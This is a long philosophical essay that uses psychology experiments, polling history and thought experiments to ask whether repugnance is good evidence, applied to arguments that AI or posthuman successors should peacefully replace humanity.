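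Some psychologists think disgust mainly affects judgements about purity, which covers sexual conduct, food taboos and misuse of the body. *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* suggests that purity offences and physical disgust may involve similar bodily sensations, so one could more easily influence the other. If so, disgust could still distort people's judgement of brain implants but not of fraud. Landy and Goodwin looked for such a difference and found none. The average effect for purity offences was, if anything, very slightly smaller than for other offences.

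They did find larger effects for bad tastes and smells than for disgusting pictures or memories, so taste remained one of the most promising places to look for a real effect.

### The bitter drink

The most impressive result with taste came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, who in 2011 gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water and had them judge Wheatley and Haidt's six original stories. Those given the bitter drink judged much more harshly, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch, roughly ten times the pooled average.

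*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reported eleven repetitions of this experiment at eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. As intended, people found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.84 out of 7 for disgustingness, against 1.36 for water. Yet the average wrongness ratings, out of 100, were similar, at 70.65 with the bitter drink, 68.94 with water and 71.29 with fruit punch. One of the statistical analyses found that people who had the bitter drink judged more harshly than people who had water. But that small gap is hard to attribute to disgust, because the average rating was slightly higher still with punch.

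The original experimenters also found a particularly strong effect among political conservatives. In the repetitions, however, conservatives judged most harshly after drinking punch.

The claim that disgust has a stronger effect on the moral judgements of people who attend to their bodies was not supported either. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* tested two large samples, with 1,412 people in total. Disgust did not directly make their judgements more severe, and sensitivity to bodily states made no detectable difference.

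Psychologists are still testing whether disgust drives moral judgement. *Scents of right and wrong* (2026) is about odours and moral judgement in adults and preschoolers. It draws on the theory that people sometimes mistake a feeling they already have for a reaction to what they are judging, especially if they haven't noticed where the feeling came from. This surely happens occasionally, but the larger experiments suggest that it seldom changes anyone's verdict.

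### What a weak effect means for Kass and his critics

Critics of Kass usually argue that disgust is morally irrelevant. May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that disgust is psychologically irrelevant. Linguists use "performance error" for a slip caused by tiredness or distraction, which doesn't reflect what the speaker knows about their language. On May's view, if disgust affects moral judgement at all, it similarly interferes with people's moral thinking and isn't part of it.

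This makes it harder for a successionist to dismiss the opposition as squeamish. If adding disgust hardly changes how people judge an act, there is little reason to expect that their objection to replacement would vanish if they stopped feeling disgusted. Learning that an objector feels disgust should therefore move the likelihood ratio only slightly towards 1. The objection may be unreliable for some other reason, but the successionist has to identify it.

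Kass's argument suffers just as much if people first judge that something is wrong and then feel disgusted, because any insight then comes from whatever produced the judgement rather than from the disgust.

May also tested whether people feel what Kass says they feel. For *Emotional Reactions to Human Reproductive Cloning* (2016), he asked Americans about their emotions as well as their moral opinions. Most of them thought human cloning was immoral and should be illegal. But their most common feelings about it were anxiety and curiosity, with disgust third, as he explained in BMJ's *How We Feel about Human Cloning* (2016). Kass might answer that he meant repugnance in a broad sense that includes dread. The experiments on disgust would then provide little evidence for or against his claim, but this answer wouldn't give him any evidence for it.

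One weakness in May's argument is that Kass was writing about disgust at an act, while the experimenters induced disgust at something else. A defender of Kass could even welcome their results, since a feeling that made people condemn Dan because of a single word in the story would be a poor moral guide. A critic can reply that disgust at the act itself may distort judgement in ways that a smell can't, because people have no separate source to attribute it to. Landy and Goodwin concede that their analysis doesn't rule out an important role for emotion, including unmeasured emotions.

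Evidence about disgust at the act itself is scarcer, but it supports the same conclusion. Landy and Goodwin describe a 2011 experiment in which Edward Royzman, Goodwin and Robert Leeman gave people dilemmas where someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than the strength of their disgust and sympathy did. The serious harm at stake made this a hard test of disgust's influence. The experiment doesn't show how people judge cases where there is apparently no harm to consider, which is how a successionist describes a peaceful and voluntary replacement.

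### People who run out of reasons

In a 2000 study that circulated widely as a manuscript, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed students about several stories of apparently harmless acts. The best known is about Julie and Mark, an adult sister and brother who sleep together once on holiday, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Whenever a student gave a reason for condemning them, the interviewer argued against it. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer repeated that the pair had used contraception. Many students eventually admitted that they couldn't explain why the act was wrong but still insisted that it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

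Haidt's research on dumbfounding looks like a laboratory version of what Kass had written about incest three years before. But Haidt drew a different lesson, that people reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and mostly use reasoning to defend them afterwards. Neither conclusion requires disgust. May observes that the research did not vary how disgusted people were, so it can't show that disgust was responsible.

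In 2015 Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Leeman asked people whether they believed the story of Julie and Mark. Most did not accept that the siblings' act was harmless. Many also thought it broke a moral rule, whether or not it hurt anyone. Once Royzman and his colleagues counted these as reasons, hardly anyone condemned the siblings without a reason.

People can give a reason that is only an excuse for their judgement. The hypnotised participants who decided that Dan was up to something found that reason only because a word had made them queasy. But people think that sex between siblings tends to end badly without being hypnotised, and an interviewer can't remove that risk by saying it is gone. "It breaks a moral rule" is harder to assess, because it may be a principle that the person applies to other cases or only a restatement of the verdict.

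This matters for Kass because his case depends on wrongs that people perceive but can't explain. If most people who condemn incest are thinking about harm, even when a story says there is none, then their horror isn't evidence of a wrong beyond the harm. Similarly, someone who says that a peaceful replacement of humanity would be "just wrong" may doubt that it would be peaceful, or that everyone would really have agreed. Such doubts are sensible objections to a real proposal, but they don't show that replacement would be wrong if the doubts were mistaken.

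### Judgements about uploading a mind

The experiments closest to the question of humanity's replacement concern mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. In 2018, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues reported four studies with 952 participants in the United States and Finland in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*. All participants read about a scientist who lets tiny machines replace his brain cells one by one while a computer takes over each cell's function. When the machines have finished, his body goes limp and he wakes up inside the computer.

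In all four studies, people who cared more about purity condemned the scientist more. The questionnaire measured this with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". In two of the studies, people also condemned him more if they were easily disgusted by sexual things, such as hearing two strangers having sex. Disgust at sources of infection, such as dog mess, made no difference. That is surprising if people see uploading as a kind of contamination, since contamination is central to Rozin's account of disgust.

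Laakasuo and his colleagues told versions of the story in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and people's approval did not differ significantly between them. In another study, it also didn't matter whether his heart stopped, so people seemed to be judging the transfer itself.

Science fiction fans were more approving of uploading in every study. Caplan, who discounts repugnance at unfamiliar things, could take this as a sign that the objection fades as people become familiar with the idea. It is just as likely that people who already like the idea read more science fiction.

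Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that reactions like Kass's stem from the sexual disgust system and intuitions about purity. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they compared people who differ in what generally disgusts them but didn't make anyone more or less disgusted by uploading. Landy and Goodwin explain how such a correlation could mislead. Morally strict people may notice more bad behaviour, including disgusting behaviour such as leaving dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgust more often. Political conservatism could also make people both easier to disgust and harsher in their moral judgements. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* adds that there is very little evidence that being easily disgusted by temperament affects moral judgement in the same way as feeling disgusted at the time. The purity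 questionnaire also measures moral opinions, so it is unsurprising that the answers predict another moral opinion.

The participants didn't find the story very disgusting. They rated how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages fell between 2.7 and 2.9. The correlations were also modest. In the last study, an extra point on the sexual disgust scale went with a drop of 0.17 in approval, also on a seven-point scale. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that sexual disgust may be related to an objection to treating a person as an object. If so, some people who score high on sexual disgust have a respectable reason for their view, one that Kass also gave when he complained that cloning turns children into products.

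Laakasuo and his colleagues report that people who condemn suicide were more approving of uploading, but this finding may be backwards. According to their description of the questionnaire, a high score meant approval of suicide. If that description is correct, people who accept suicide were more approving of uploading. The association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other moral attitudes, so the possible error matters little.

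A follow-up, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), used almost the same story with 1,007 people. Average approval of uploading was 4.58 out of 7 among people who believed that death is the end, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. All three are near the midpoint of 4, so most people evidently don't regard uploading as an abomination. People who felt more strongly that their own life matters in the universe approved less, but the correlation was only −0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in approval. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

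They also cite earlier findings that people with utilitarian or Machiavellian attitudes are more accepting of uploading. Using the link with Machiavellianism to discredit enthusiasts would be no better an argument than pointing to opponents' sexual disgust. Knowing what sort of person tends to hold a view is weak evidence about whether it is right.

Uploading one scientist is also very different from replacing humanity, because he chooses it, expects to survive it, and leaves everyone else as they were. In one of the 2018 studies, people who were more anxious about death tended to approve of uploading, presumably because they saw it as a way to go on living. Succession offers most people no such hope, because the successors would be somebody else. The same fear of death could therefore make a person favour uploading and oppose replacement.

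The studies are most relevant to a future in which people turn themselves into posthumans by uploading. They are less relevant to machines that engineers build from scratch, which would be unlikely to disgust people if Rozin's account is right. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, report that some psychologists likewise limit disgust's role in moral condemnation to offences involving things like gore or aberrant sex, while others give it a wider role.

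## The historical record of repugnance

Experiments with smells and bitter drinks can show what changes a moral judgment, but not whether the judgment was right. People turn to history to argue about that. Kass's critics list things that once repelled people and now seem harmless, while his defenders list cases in which people were right to be horrified. Pollsters have tracked a few of these reactions for decades, but they have nearly always asked about approval rather than repugnance.

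### Interracial marriage

Gallup first asked Americans about marriages between Black and white people in 1958, and 4% approved. Only 20% approved in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide. Approval passed 50% in 1997, when it jumped from 48% to 64%. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports the latest figure, 94%.

Younger generations replaced older ones over those years, but many people also changed their minds. In 1991, 64% of adults under 30 approved, as did 56% of those aged 30 to 49. Thirty years later most of these people were over 50, and 91% of Americans in that age group approved.

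The feeling was also never as universal as the early figures suggest. In 1968, 56% of non-white adults already approved, compared with 17% of white adults. This gap is roughly what Nussbaum's account of projective disgust would predict. It suggests that any widespread repugnance can be checked by asking the people it is aimed at, though this is impossible with successors who don't exist yet.

### In vitro fertilisation

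Ronald Bailey, a science journalist, thinks the public regularly goes from "yuck" to "yippee" about new technologies. His main example in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* is in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in July 1978, and within two weeks Gallup had asked 2,684 Americans about the procedure. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 60% favoured IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% would use it if they couldn't otherwise have a child.

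The two polls asked different questions, so the difference between their results is not clear evidence of a sudden conversion. According to Weber's *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, the 1969 result also covered artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood. The 1978 question asked people to choose between opposing IVF because it was "not natural" and favouring it because it would help infertile couples, which left little room for anyone worried about safety or embryos.

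The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* accuses people who say the public was first repelled by IVF and later accepted it of rewriting history to make cloning and designer babies look inevitable. It maintains that the public reaction in 1978 was "fascination and approval". *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'* calls the British press's approach "straightforwardly celebratory". The stronger resistance came from British medical and scientific leaders. *Robert Edwards*, a history of the IVF pioneer's work, describes their "almost visceral reactions against IVF", which gave way only after Louise Brown's birth. So the people who overcame their repugnance to IVF may have been these leaders more than the general public.

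Later changes in public opinion were modest. In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in 2024, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong. But only 49% thought it acceptable to destroy leftover frozen embryos, and 43% did not. The birth of a healthy baby addressed the fear about what IVF would produce, but not the objection to destroying embryos.

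Kass was an early opponent of IVF. In 1972 he argued, in a passage he later quoted in his cloning essay, that making babies without sex would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. After Louise Brown's birth, he told a federal ethics board that a married couple could use IVF to have their own child without disrespecting human life. He still doubted whether the practice as a whole was wise, and he opposed surrogate pregnancy and most experiments on embryos. His change of position resembles what Midgley recommended, because he worked out that his worry was largely about clear lines of descent, which a couple's own child did not threaten.

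### Transplants and cloning

Organ transplantation should be a hard case for Kass. Surgeons cut up a corpse and put part of it into someone else's body, which is close to two of his six examples, the mutilation of a corpse and the eating of human flesh. Kass saw the resemblance himself, and The New Atlantis quotes him describing transplantation as "a noble form of cannibalism". Yet *Organs For Sale* (Chirichigno, 2002), a summary of a 1992 essay by Kass, reports that he found donation perfectly acceptable and wanted to encourage it, but was troubled by the sale of organs.

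A 1991 poll found 84% of Americans in favour of organ donation, and a 2012 survey for HRSA, a federal health agency, found 94.9%. Both came decades after the first successful transplants in the 1950s, so they can't show how many people had to overcome repugnance. Some unease may remain, since organs are still scarce despite this support. In any case, Kass evidently thinks that saving a life can outweigh even the kind of repugnance he trusts most.

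Opinion on human cloning has hardly changed. Kass complained in 1998 that films and jokes had "softened up" the public, and in the same year Adam Wolfson wrote in *Liberalism and Cloning* (Washington Examiner, 1998) that the alarm over Dolly had already dissipated. But Gallup found that 88% of Americans thought human cloning morally wrong in 2001. The figure never fell below 81% in later years, and in May 2026 it was 86%. Caplan expected people to get used to cloning, and these results count against that prediction too.

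Bailey predicts that most people will accept human cloning once the first healthy clone is born. Polls on animal cloning give some reason to doubt this. Healthy cloned animals have existed since Dolly, but only 27% of Americans found animal cloning acceptable in 2026, the lowest share yet, after a rise from 31% in 2001 to 40% in 2018. Human cloning may be different, because people may change their minds when they see parents delighted with a healthy cloned child.

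It is also unclear whether these polls measure repugnance. Kass and Callahan (2001) attributed Kass's own objections to the American public, though their article cites no poll showing that the public shares them. If it does, the steady 86% may reflect those objections more than repugnance.

### When revulsion was ahead of the authorities

In 1788 British abolitionists began circulating a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed hundreds of captives laid side by side in the hold. As they expected, it horrified people who had never seen such a ship. Parliament had protected the slave trade for generations and did not abolish it until 1807. Torture was also legal in criminal procedure in much of Europe when Cesare Beccaria attacked it in 1764.

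A more recent case is the syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with the disease and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, was appalled and complained in 1966. A panel of experts reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. The study ended in 1972, after newspapers reported it and the public was also appalled.

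Leaders have sometimes asked people to master their revulsion, and overcoming it is not always progress. In a speech in October 1943, Heinrich Himmler praised SS officers for having stood among hundreds of corpses and remained "decent".

These are the best cases for Kass's side, but they support only the weak reading of his argument. Each had victims, and people could explain what was wrong. The diagram of the *Brookes* was effective because it made viewers notice a harm, not because it revealed some wrong beyond the harm. Being right about one practice did not make people right about others. Many Americans who abhorred slavery also abhorred interracial marriage.

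### Why the cases give no success rate

Repugnance was right about slavery, torture and Tuskegee, and wrong about interracial marriage, transplants and most of IVF, with cloning undecided. That is three out of six decided cases, but the figure doesn't show how reliable repugnance is, because choosing other cases would change it. Bailey adds to the errors contraception and donor insemination, which an Archbishop of Canterbury wanted to make a crime in 1958, but he chose technologies that people came to accept. His article begins with the Nobel Prize that Robert Edwards won in 2010 for IVF. António Egas Moniz won the same prize in 1949 for the lobotomy, which people first welcomed and later found repugnant.

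A list of past repugnances also leaves out the ones that nobody overcame. Suppose people have 100 repugnances, of which 90 are sound and ten are mistaken. Nobody campaigns for father-daughter incest or for eating the dead, so the 90 persist unnoticed. Reformers overturn eight of the ten mistakes. A historian who collects repugnances that people used to have will find only those eight, and may conclude that repugnance is nearly always wrong, although 90 of the original 100 were sound. The two surviving mistakes distort the record in the opposite direction, because everyone still believes they are sound.

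Even with a complete list, someone would have to decide which repugnances were mistaken, usually by checking what people think now. But if Kass is right about habituation, present approval may not be evidence that the earlier reaction was wrong. Present opinion can also shift within a few years, presumably without any change in the morality of the behavior being judged. Gallup reports in *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* that the share of Americans who call birth control morally acceptable fell from 90% in 2024 to 83% in 2026, and that the long trend towards permissive attitudes has largely stalled or reversed.

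Either side could cite the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's change of mind about cloning. In the early 1970s he argued that cloning would turn human beings into objects. By 1997 he was questioning whether he had been in any position to predict which technologies deserved an outright ban. The Washington Examiner presents this change as the decay of a once serious liberalism, though Tribe could describe it as learning.

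People also disagree about whether repugnance at IVF was justified. Some bioethicists say that Kass was wrong to worry about its risks to children, while First Things' *And They Make Fun of Leon Kass* says that studies have since proved him right. Both sides may have a point. If IVF does carry some extra risk, his warning about safety was accurate, but that wouldn't mean parents who used it did wrong.

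A change in opinion was probably a correction if people learned that their repugnance depended on something false, or began listening to those it hurt. This happened with interracial marriage, and with the fear that IVF would produce abnormal children. If only time passed, the change is weak evidence of anything. But telling these cases apart requires moral judgement about what counts as a hurt or a relevant fact, so history can't be used to measure the reliability of repugnance independently of people's other moral views.

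### Which past cases succession resembles

If a few companies or governments imposed the replacement of humanity, it would belong in the same category as slavery and the Tuskegee syphilis study. Powerful people would be doing something terrible to others who had not agreed to it, perhaps while assuring them that it served a greater good. Revulsion has been a fairly reliable guide in such cases once people see what is happening, though the harm alone would be reason enough to object.

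A slow and voluntary succession is harder to classify. Like IVF, it would be a new way of bringing minds into the world, and the first posthuman children might win people over as Louise Brown did. But doctors could test IVF one birth at a time and could have stopped if the children had been ill, whereas the last step of a succession cannot be tested this way.

Successionists may prefer the comparison with interracial marriage, which repelled a dominant group because it regarded the other group as alien. The comparison is a fair reason not to hold artificial minds in contempt. But accepting interracial marriage meant letting other couples live as they wished, and it didn't require anyone to disappear. Someone could likewise accept artificial minds as neighbours or spouses without wanting them to replace humanity.

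Human cloning may be the closest case. In 1972 the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin, quoted in the Washington Examiner, objected to it partly because it might lead to the remaking of human nature. He wrote that this power would be man's capacity "to destroy himself through transformation into another creature", one that was "perhaps better, but not man". He was objecting to succession 25 years before the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced. But there is no agreed verdict on cloning, so the case doesn't help establish a track record for repugnance.

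### The argument from unequal errors

People may have to decide about succession without knowing how reliable their repugnance is. A simple calculation shows when they should heed it anyway. Let *p* be the probability that the repugnance is right, *L* the loss from a wrongful and irreversible replacement, and *D* the loss from refusing a replacement that would have been fine. Ignoring the repugnance has an expected loss of *pL*, and heeding it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*. Heeding it is better when

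*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*

If *p* is 0.1, this becomes 0.1*L* > 0.9*D*, so heeding the repugnance is better only if *L* is more than nine times *D*. If *p* is 0.5, *L* only has to be larger than *D*. If *p* is 0.01, *L* has to be more than 99 times *D*.

How strongly repugnance counts as evidence affects the result through *p*. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.25, and *L* then needs to be only three times *D*. For someone who thinks the reaction is no evidence, *p* stays at 0.1 and *L* must be nine times *D*. That person can still oppose replacement if the possible loss is great enough.

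The argument does not always favour the status quo, though it can look like status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for how things already are. For IVF in the 1970s, *L* was limited because doctors could stop, while *D* turned out to be large. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* puts the number of births from assisted reproduction at more than five million worldwide. Tribe similarly warned, in discussing cloning, that a society that bans innovations merely for defying nature may stunt its own growth. Opponents of succession think the balance is different in their case, because *L* would include nearly everything people care about, for ever, whereas humanity would carry on after a needless refusal.

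### If refusing is also a great loss

A successionist will reply that this leaves out the successors. If their welfare counts, refusing to make way for them could prevent trillions of happy lives. Let *H* be the value of a future with humans and *S* the value of a better one with successors, so that *D* is *S* − *H*. Suppose replacement goes wrong only if the successors feel nothing, so that *L* equals *H*. With *p* at 0.1, heeding the repugnance is better only if *H* is more than nine times *S* − *H*, or *S* is less than about 1.11 times *H*. A future 12% better than the human one would therefore be enough to favour replacement, and successionists hope for much more than that.

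Opponents can dispute these values, and the formula can't settle such disputes. Many philosophers deny that failing to create a happy being is a loss to anyone, and on their view *D* is much smaller. Others would say that ending humanity without good reason is wrong in a way that adding up welfare doesn't capture, which makes *L* larger.

Another answer is that people could delay replacement without refusing it permanently. Suppose the future could last a billion years and people wait a thousand years to learn more. If the value of the better future is spread evenly over time, waiting loses a millionth of *D*. With *p* still at 0.1, waiting is then better unless *D* is more than about 110,000 times *L*. In the meantime, people could find out whether artificial minds are conscious and how humans and posthumans get on together.

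The calculation assumes that a thousand years would settle the question and that the choice would still be open at the end. Humanity might destroy itself first, and Sutton doubts that anyone could hold back every developer for so long. Anyone alive now who hopes to survive by uploading would also lose that chance for good. Each generation could repeat the calculation and wait another thousand years, so people who recommend delay should say what discovery would persuade them to end it. A decline in repugnance wouldn't be enough, since people might simply have got used to the idea.

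## Thought experiments that remove the disgust

No past event closely resembles a peaceful succession, so philosophers use imagined cases. They describe a replacement without slime, killing or mindless machines, and ask whether it still seems wrong. If an objection disappears when one feature changes, that feature probably caused it. An objection that survives every change must have some other explanation.

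### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The most careful argument for replacement leaves out nearly everything that makes people recoil. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, proposes that humanity should bring about its own extinction once it can build artificial beings with much better lives than ours. Nobody would kill or force anyone. People would have fewer biological children, or none, and create artificial ones instead. His reasoning is roughly this:

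1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. The builders can leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires, so these minds can have much better lives.
3. If people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations will be.
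4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and would produce more wellbeing if they went to artificial beings.
5. So humanity should die out and leave its resources to them.

He defends step 3, the moral premise, by starting from the common belief that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. A different energy policy would lead different couples to meet, so the people who suffer from ours would otherwise never have existed, and it doesn't make them worse off than they would have been. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one. But if people must not choose the worse-off population for a small gain, it is hard to see why they may reject the better-off one to avoid a small loss.

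A critic can accept the climate example without accepting step 3. Perhaps people owe future generations decent lives but not the best possible ones. On that view, people would have a duty to prevent a human future only if it were bad, not merely second best.

Step 4 is easier to defend. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a case where the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would give 120 times as much life for the same energy. They also suggest that evolution made human pleasures weaker than human pains, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers could give digital minds pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

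Shiller anticipates the objection that struggle and failure make life deeper. He replies that designers could give artificial beings the ideal amount of both, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had it. If variety is valuable, he adds, artificial beings could be more varied than people. He also allows that a small number of humans might remain for the sake of diversity, which is a large concession because a world with some humans left is not a case of succession.

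Voluntary extinction could be slow and undramatic. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half as large as the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But humanity would survive if a few thousand people kept having larger families, and Shiller does not claim that anyone should stop them. So unless everyone agreed to take part, his argument supports a much smaller population rather than extinction.

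Shiller knows that readers will feel what he calls "repulsion", which he attributes to an understandable attachment to our own species. In a footnote, he mentions a stronger proposal that he finds about as plausible, to eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial beings too. Anyone appalled by this has a reason to look again at step 3. Shiller himself says that people may treat the whole argument as a *reductio*, a proof that its assumptions lead somewhere unacceptable.

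### Empty successors and armed ones

Shiller stipulates that the successors are conscious and flourishing. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander tells two stories that show how much our judgement of replacement depends on this. In the optimistic one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live peacefully beside humans, and some merge with them. The AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about politics and remember us fondly. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

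Humanity may disappear in both stories, but Alexander could consider an outcome "basically fine" or "catastrophic" depending on which story it resembled. He thinks the end of consciousness might be a total loss. He would also accept successors more readily if they were distinct individuals, and he hopes they would care about art and philosophy. He doubts that merging with AI will save people from replacement, citing chess, where teams of grandmasters and computers beat computers alone for about ten years, after which the human added nothing.

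Even with all his conditions met, Alexander reports "a residual core of resistance". To explain it, he imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, but he would still want humans to defeat them. He compares this to Native Americans not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property settle the matter. The example therefore reintroduces the killing that the optimistic story had left out. He adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not use force, so little of his resistance may remain when no force is involved.

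### Williams's wiser aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams also imagined aliens, but his are benevolent. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006 after his death, he observes that science fiction makes such cases too easy, because its hostile aliens are slimy or metallic and its friendly ones are furry or cute. So he gives his kind aliens faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live with us, "rather closely". A philosopher might say that their kindness matters morally and their looks don't. Williams is less sure, and asks what we should do if they also wanted, in their unaggressive way, to make the world more disgusting.

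He then removes the disgust by making the next aliens moderately good-looking. They are much better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Finally, he supposes that benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted aliens conclude that humans cannot be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone.

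Williams does not claim that such aliens would have to reach this conclusion. His target is the person who thinks that every human attachment needs a justification that any rational being could accept. Such a person might agree with the aliens, and if they were reluctant to, they could not be sure that their reluctance was more than self-serving prejudice. Williams calls the people who side with the aliens "collaborators" and those who oppose them "resisters", and says that only one question seems left: "Which side are you on?" He never says that joining the aliens would be a betrayal, but the word "collaborator" suggests it, because it is used for people who help an occupying enemy.

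Williams's story draws on his view that the universe has no point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. Humans are important to us, and he thinks that "it's a human being" can be a moral reason without further support. Matthew Barnett, who argues that AIs will probably deserve moral consideration, writes in *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months* that anyone who treats them differently should identify a specific ethical reason. Williams could answer that loyalty to one's species is such a reason. Grau (2016) defends him in *A Sensible Speciesism?* against critics who consider this loyalty a group bias like racism.

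Williams also rejects the impartial standpoint from which the aliens seem to judge. Some utilitarians ask people to imagine an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that taking on all this suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet. Shiller moves closer to that conclusion in a footnote about eradicating animals, which he justifies partly by their suffering.

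His last case removes disgust and malice but still involves compulsion, since the aliens would be removing people who want to stay. If the aliens instead only explained their reasons and persuaded everyone to have no more children, there would be no invader to resist, and the question about sides would lose much of its force.

### How much species loyalty weighs

One of Williams's examples can be used to measure this loyalty. He says that when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, that fact alone leads them to send help. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change the details in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. If the trapped humans are permanently unconscious, the call for help is far less compelling. If a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the mental capacities of a person, they think the rescuer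 must save the extraterrestrial. They find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human if both are persons.

Only the last choice is a sign of loyalty to humans as such. Pugh and colleagues suggest that this loyalty could rest on the history humans share, but they call it a very weak reason that applies only after people have met their more stringent duties to non-human persons.

But a weak reason might be enough to reject a voluntary succession. The extraterrestrial in the fire exists and will die without help, while the successors Shiller describes do not exist yet. Philosophers who think no one loses anything when a happy being is not created could reject the succession because of even a slight preference for humanity.

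### Kinder, happier people in place of one's family

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and would not have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but she objects that successionists deny her preference for her own kind altogether.

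The comparison is powerful partly because it involves killing and sterilisation. In a cleaner version, her family would be unharmed and she would choose whether to give up having children so that strangers could raise kinder ones. Many people would refuse. But some people already choose to adopt or to have no children, and few of us think they have wronged their relatives.

Panickssery accepts the disappearance of humanity in one case, where improvement is extremely gradual and each generation descends from the last and endorses the change. She likens this to the evolution of apes into humans. She contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. However good the llamas are, she objects to them because they are not the chimpanzees' descendants.

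She tests this with a stranger case, in which a computer simulates her family and its evolution at enormous speed, and the remote descendants then leave the simulation to repopulate the world. She thinks this might be fine if the simulation were faithful and everyone along the way had a full life. She is unsure whether it would be fine to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on and endorse each step. The speed of change therefore matters less to her than an unbroken line of people whose lives matter in their own right.

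Several readers who replied to Panickssery also accepted gradual change. One could endorse a future where humanity chose to stop most natural reproduction and people slowly altered their bodies and minds until they were no longer made of flesh. Another thought that people might come to love artificial successors as they love grandchildren, but would want to meet them first. A third saw a problem with requiring that each step be endorsed, because when he was younger he had fought for months against changes he now entirely approves of. If approval often comes only afterwards, people can't use it to decide in advance which steps to allow, and each generation will tend to approve of whatever produced it.

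The unease extends beyond machines to better humans. *I want to be replaced*, whose author looks forward to such humans, describes how people react when told about future generations who are vastly healthier, happier and more intelligent. They often reply that such people are "so … different".

### Keeping a valuable thing instead of a better one

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives a general theory of this kind of attachment. He defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen was a socialist, and by conservatism he meant this bias, not right-wing politics.

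Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the bias with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the sculptor could have broken up the statue and used its rare material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, people who agreed to this would treat *David* as a mere container for beauty. Cohen called the value they overlook "particular value". He also recognised "personal value", which depends on someone's relationship to a thing. A family that put down its arthritic old dog to make room for a livelier puppy would ignore both kinds of value.

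Cohen applied both ideas to humanity. He held that people are valuable creatures and that we have an additional reason to preserve them, "that they are us". He would not want to remove all our bad features, since they are part of the package that we cherish. But he accepted that a replacement could be good enough to outweigh the bias, in which case people should still regret what they had lost. His theory therefore doesn't rule out succession, but the successors would have to be better than us by an amount the theory doesn't specify.

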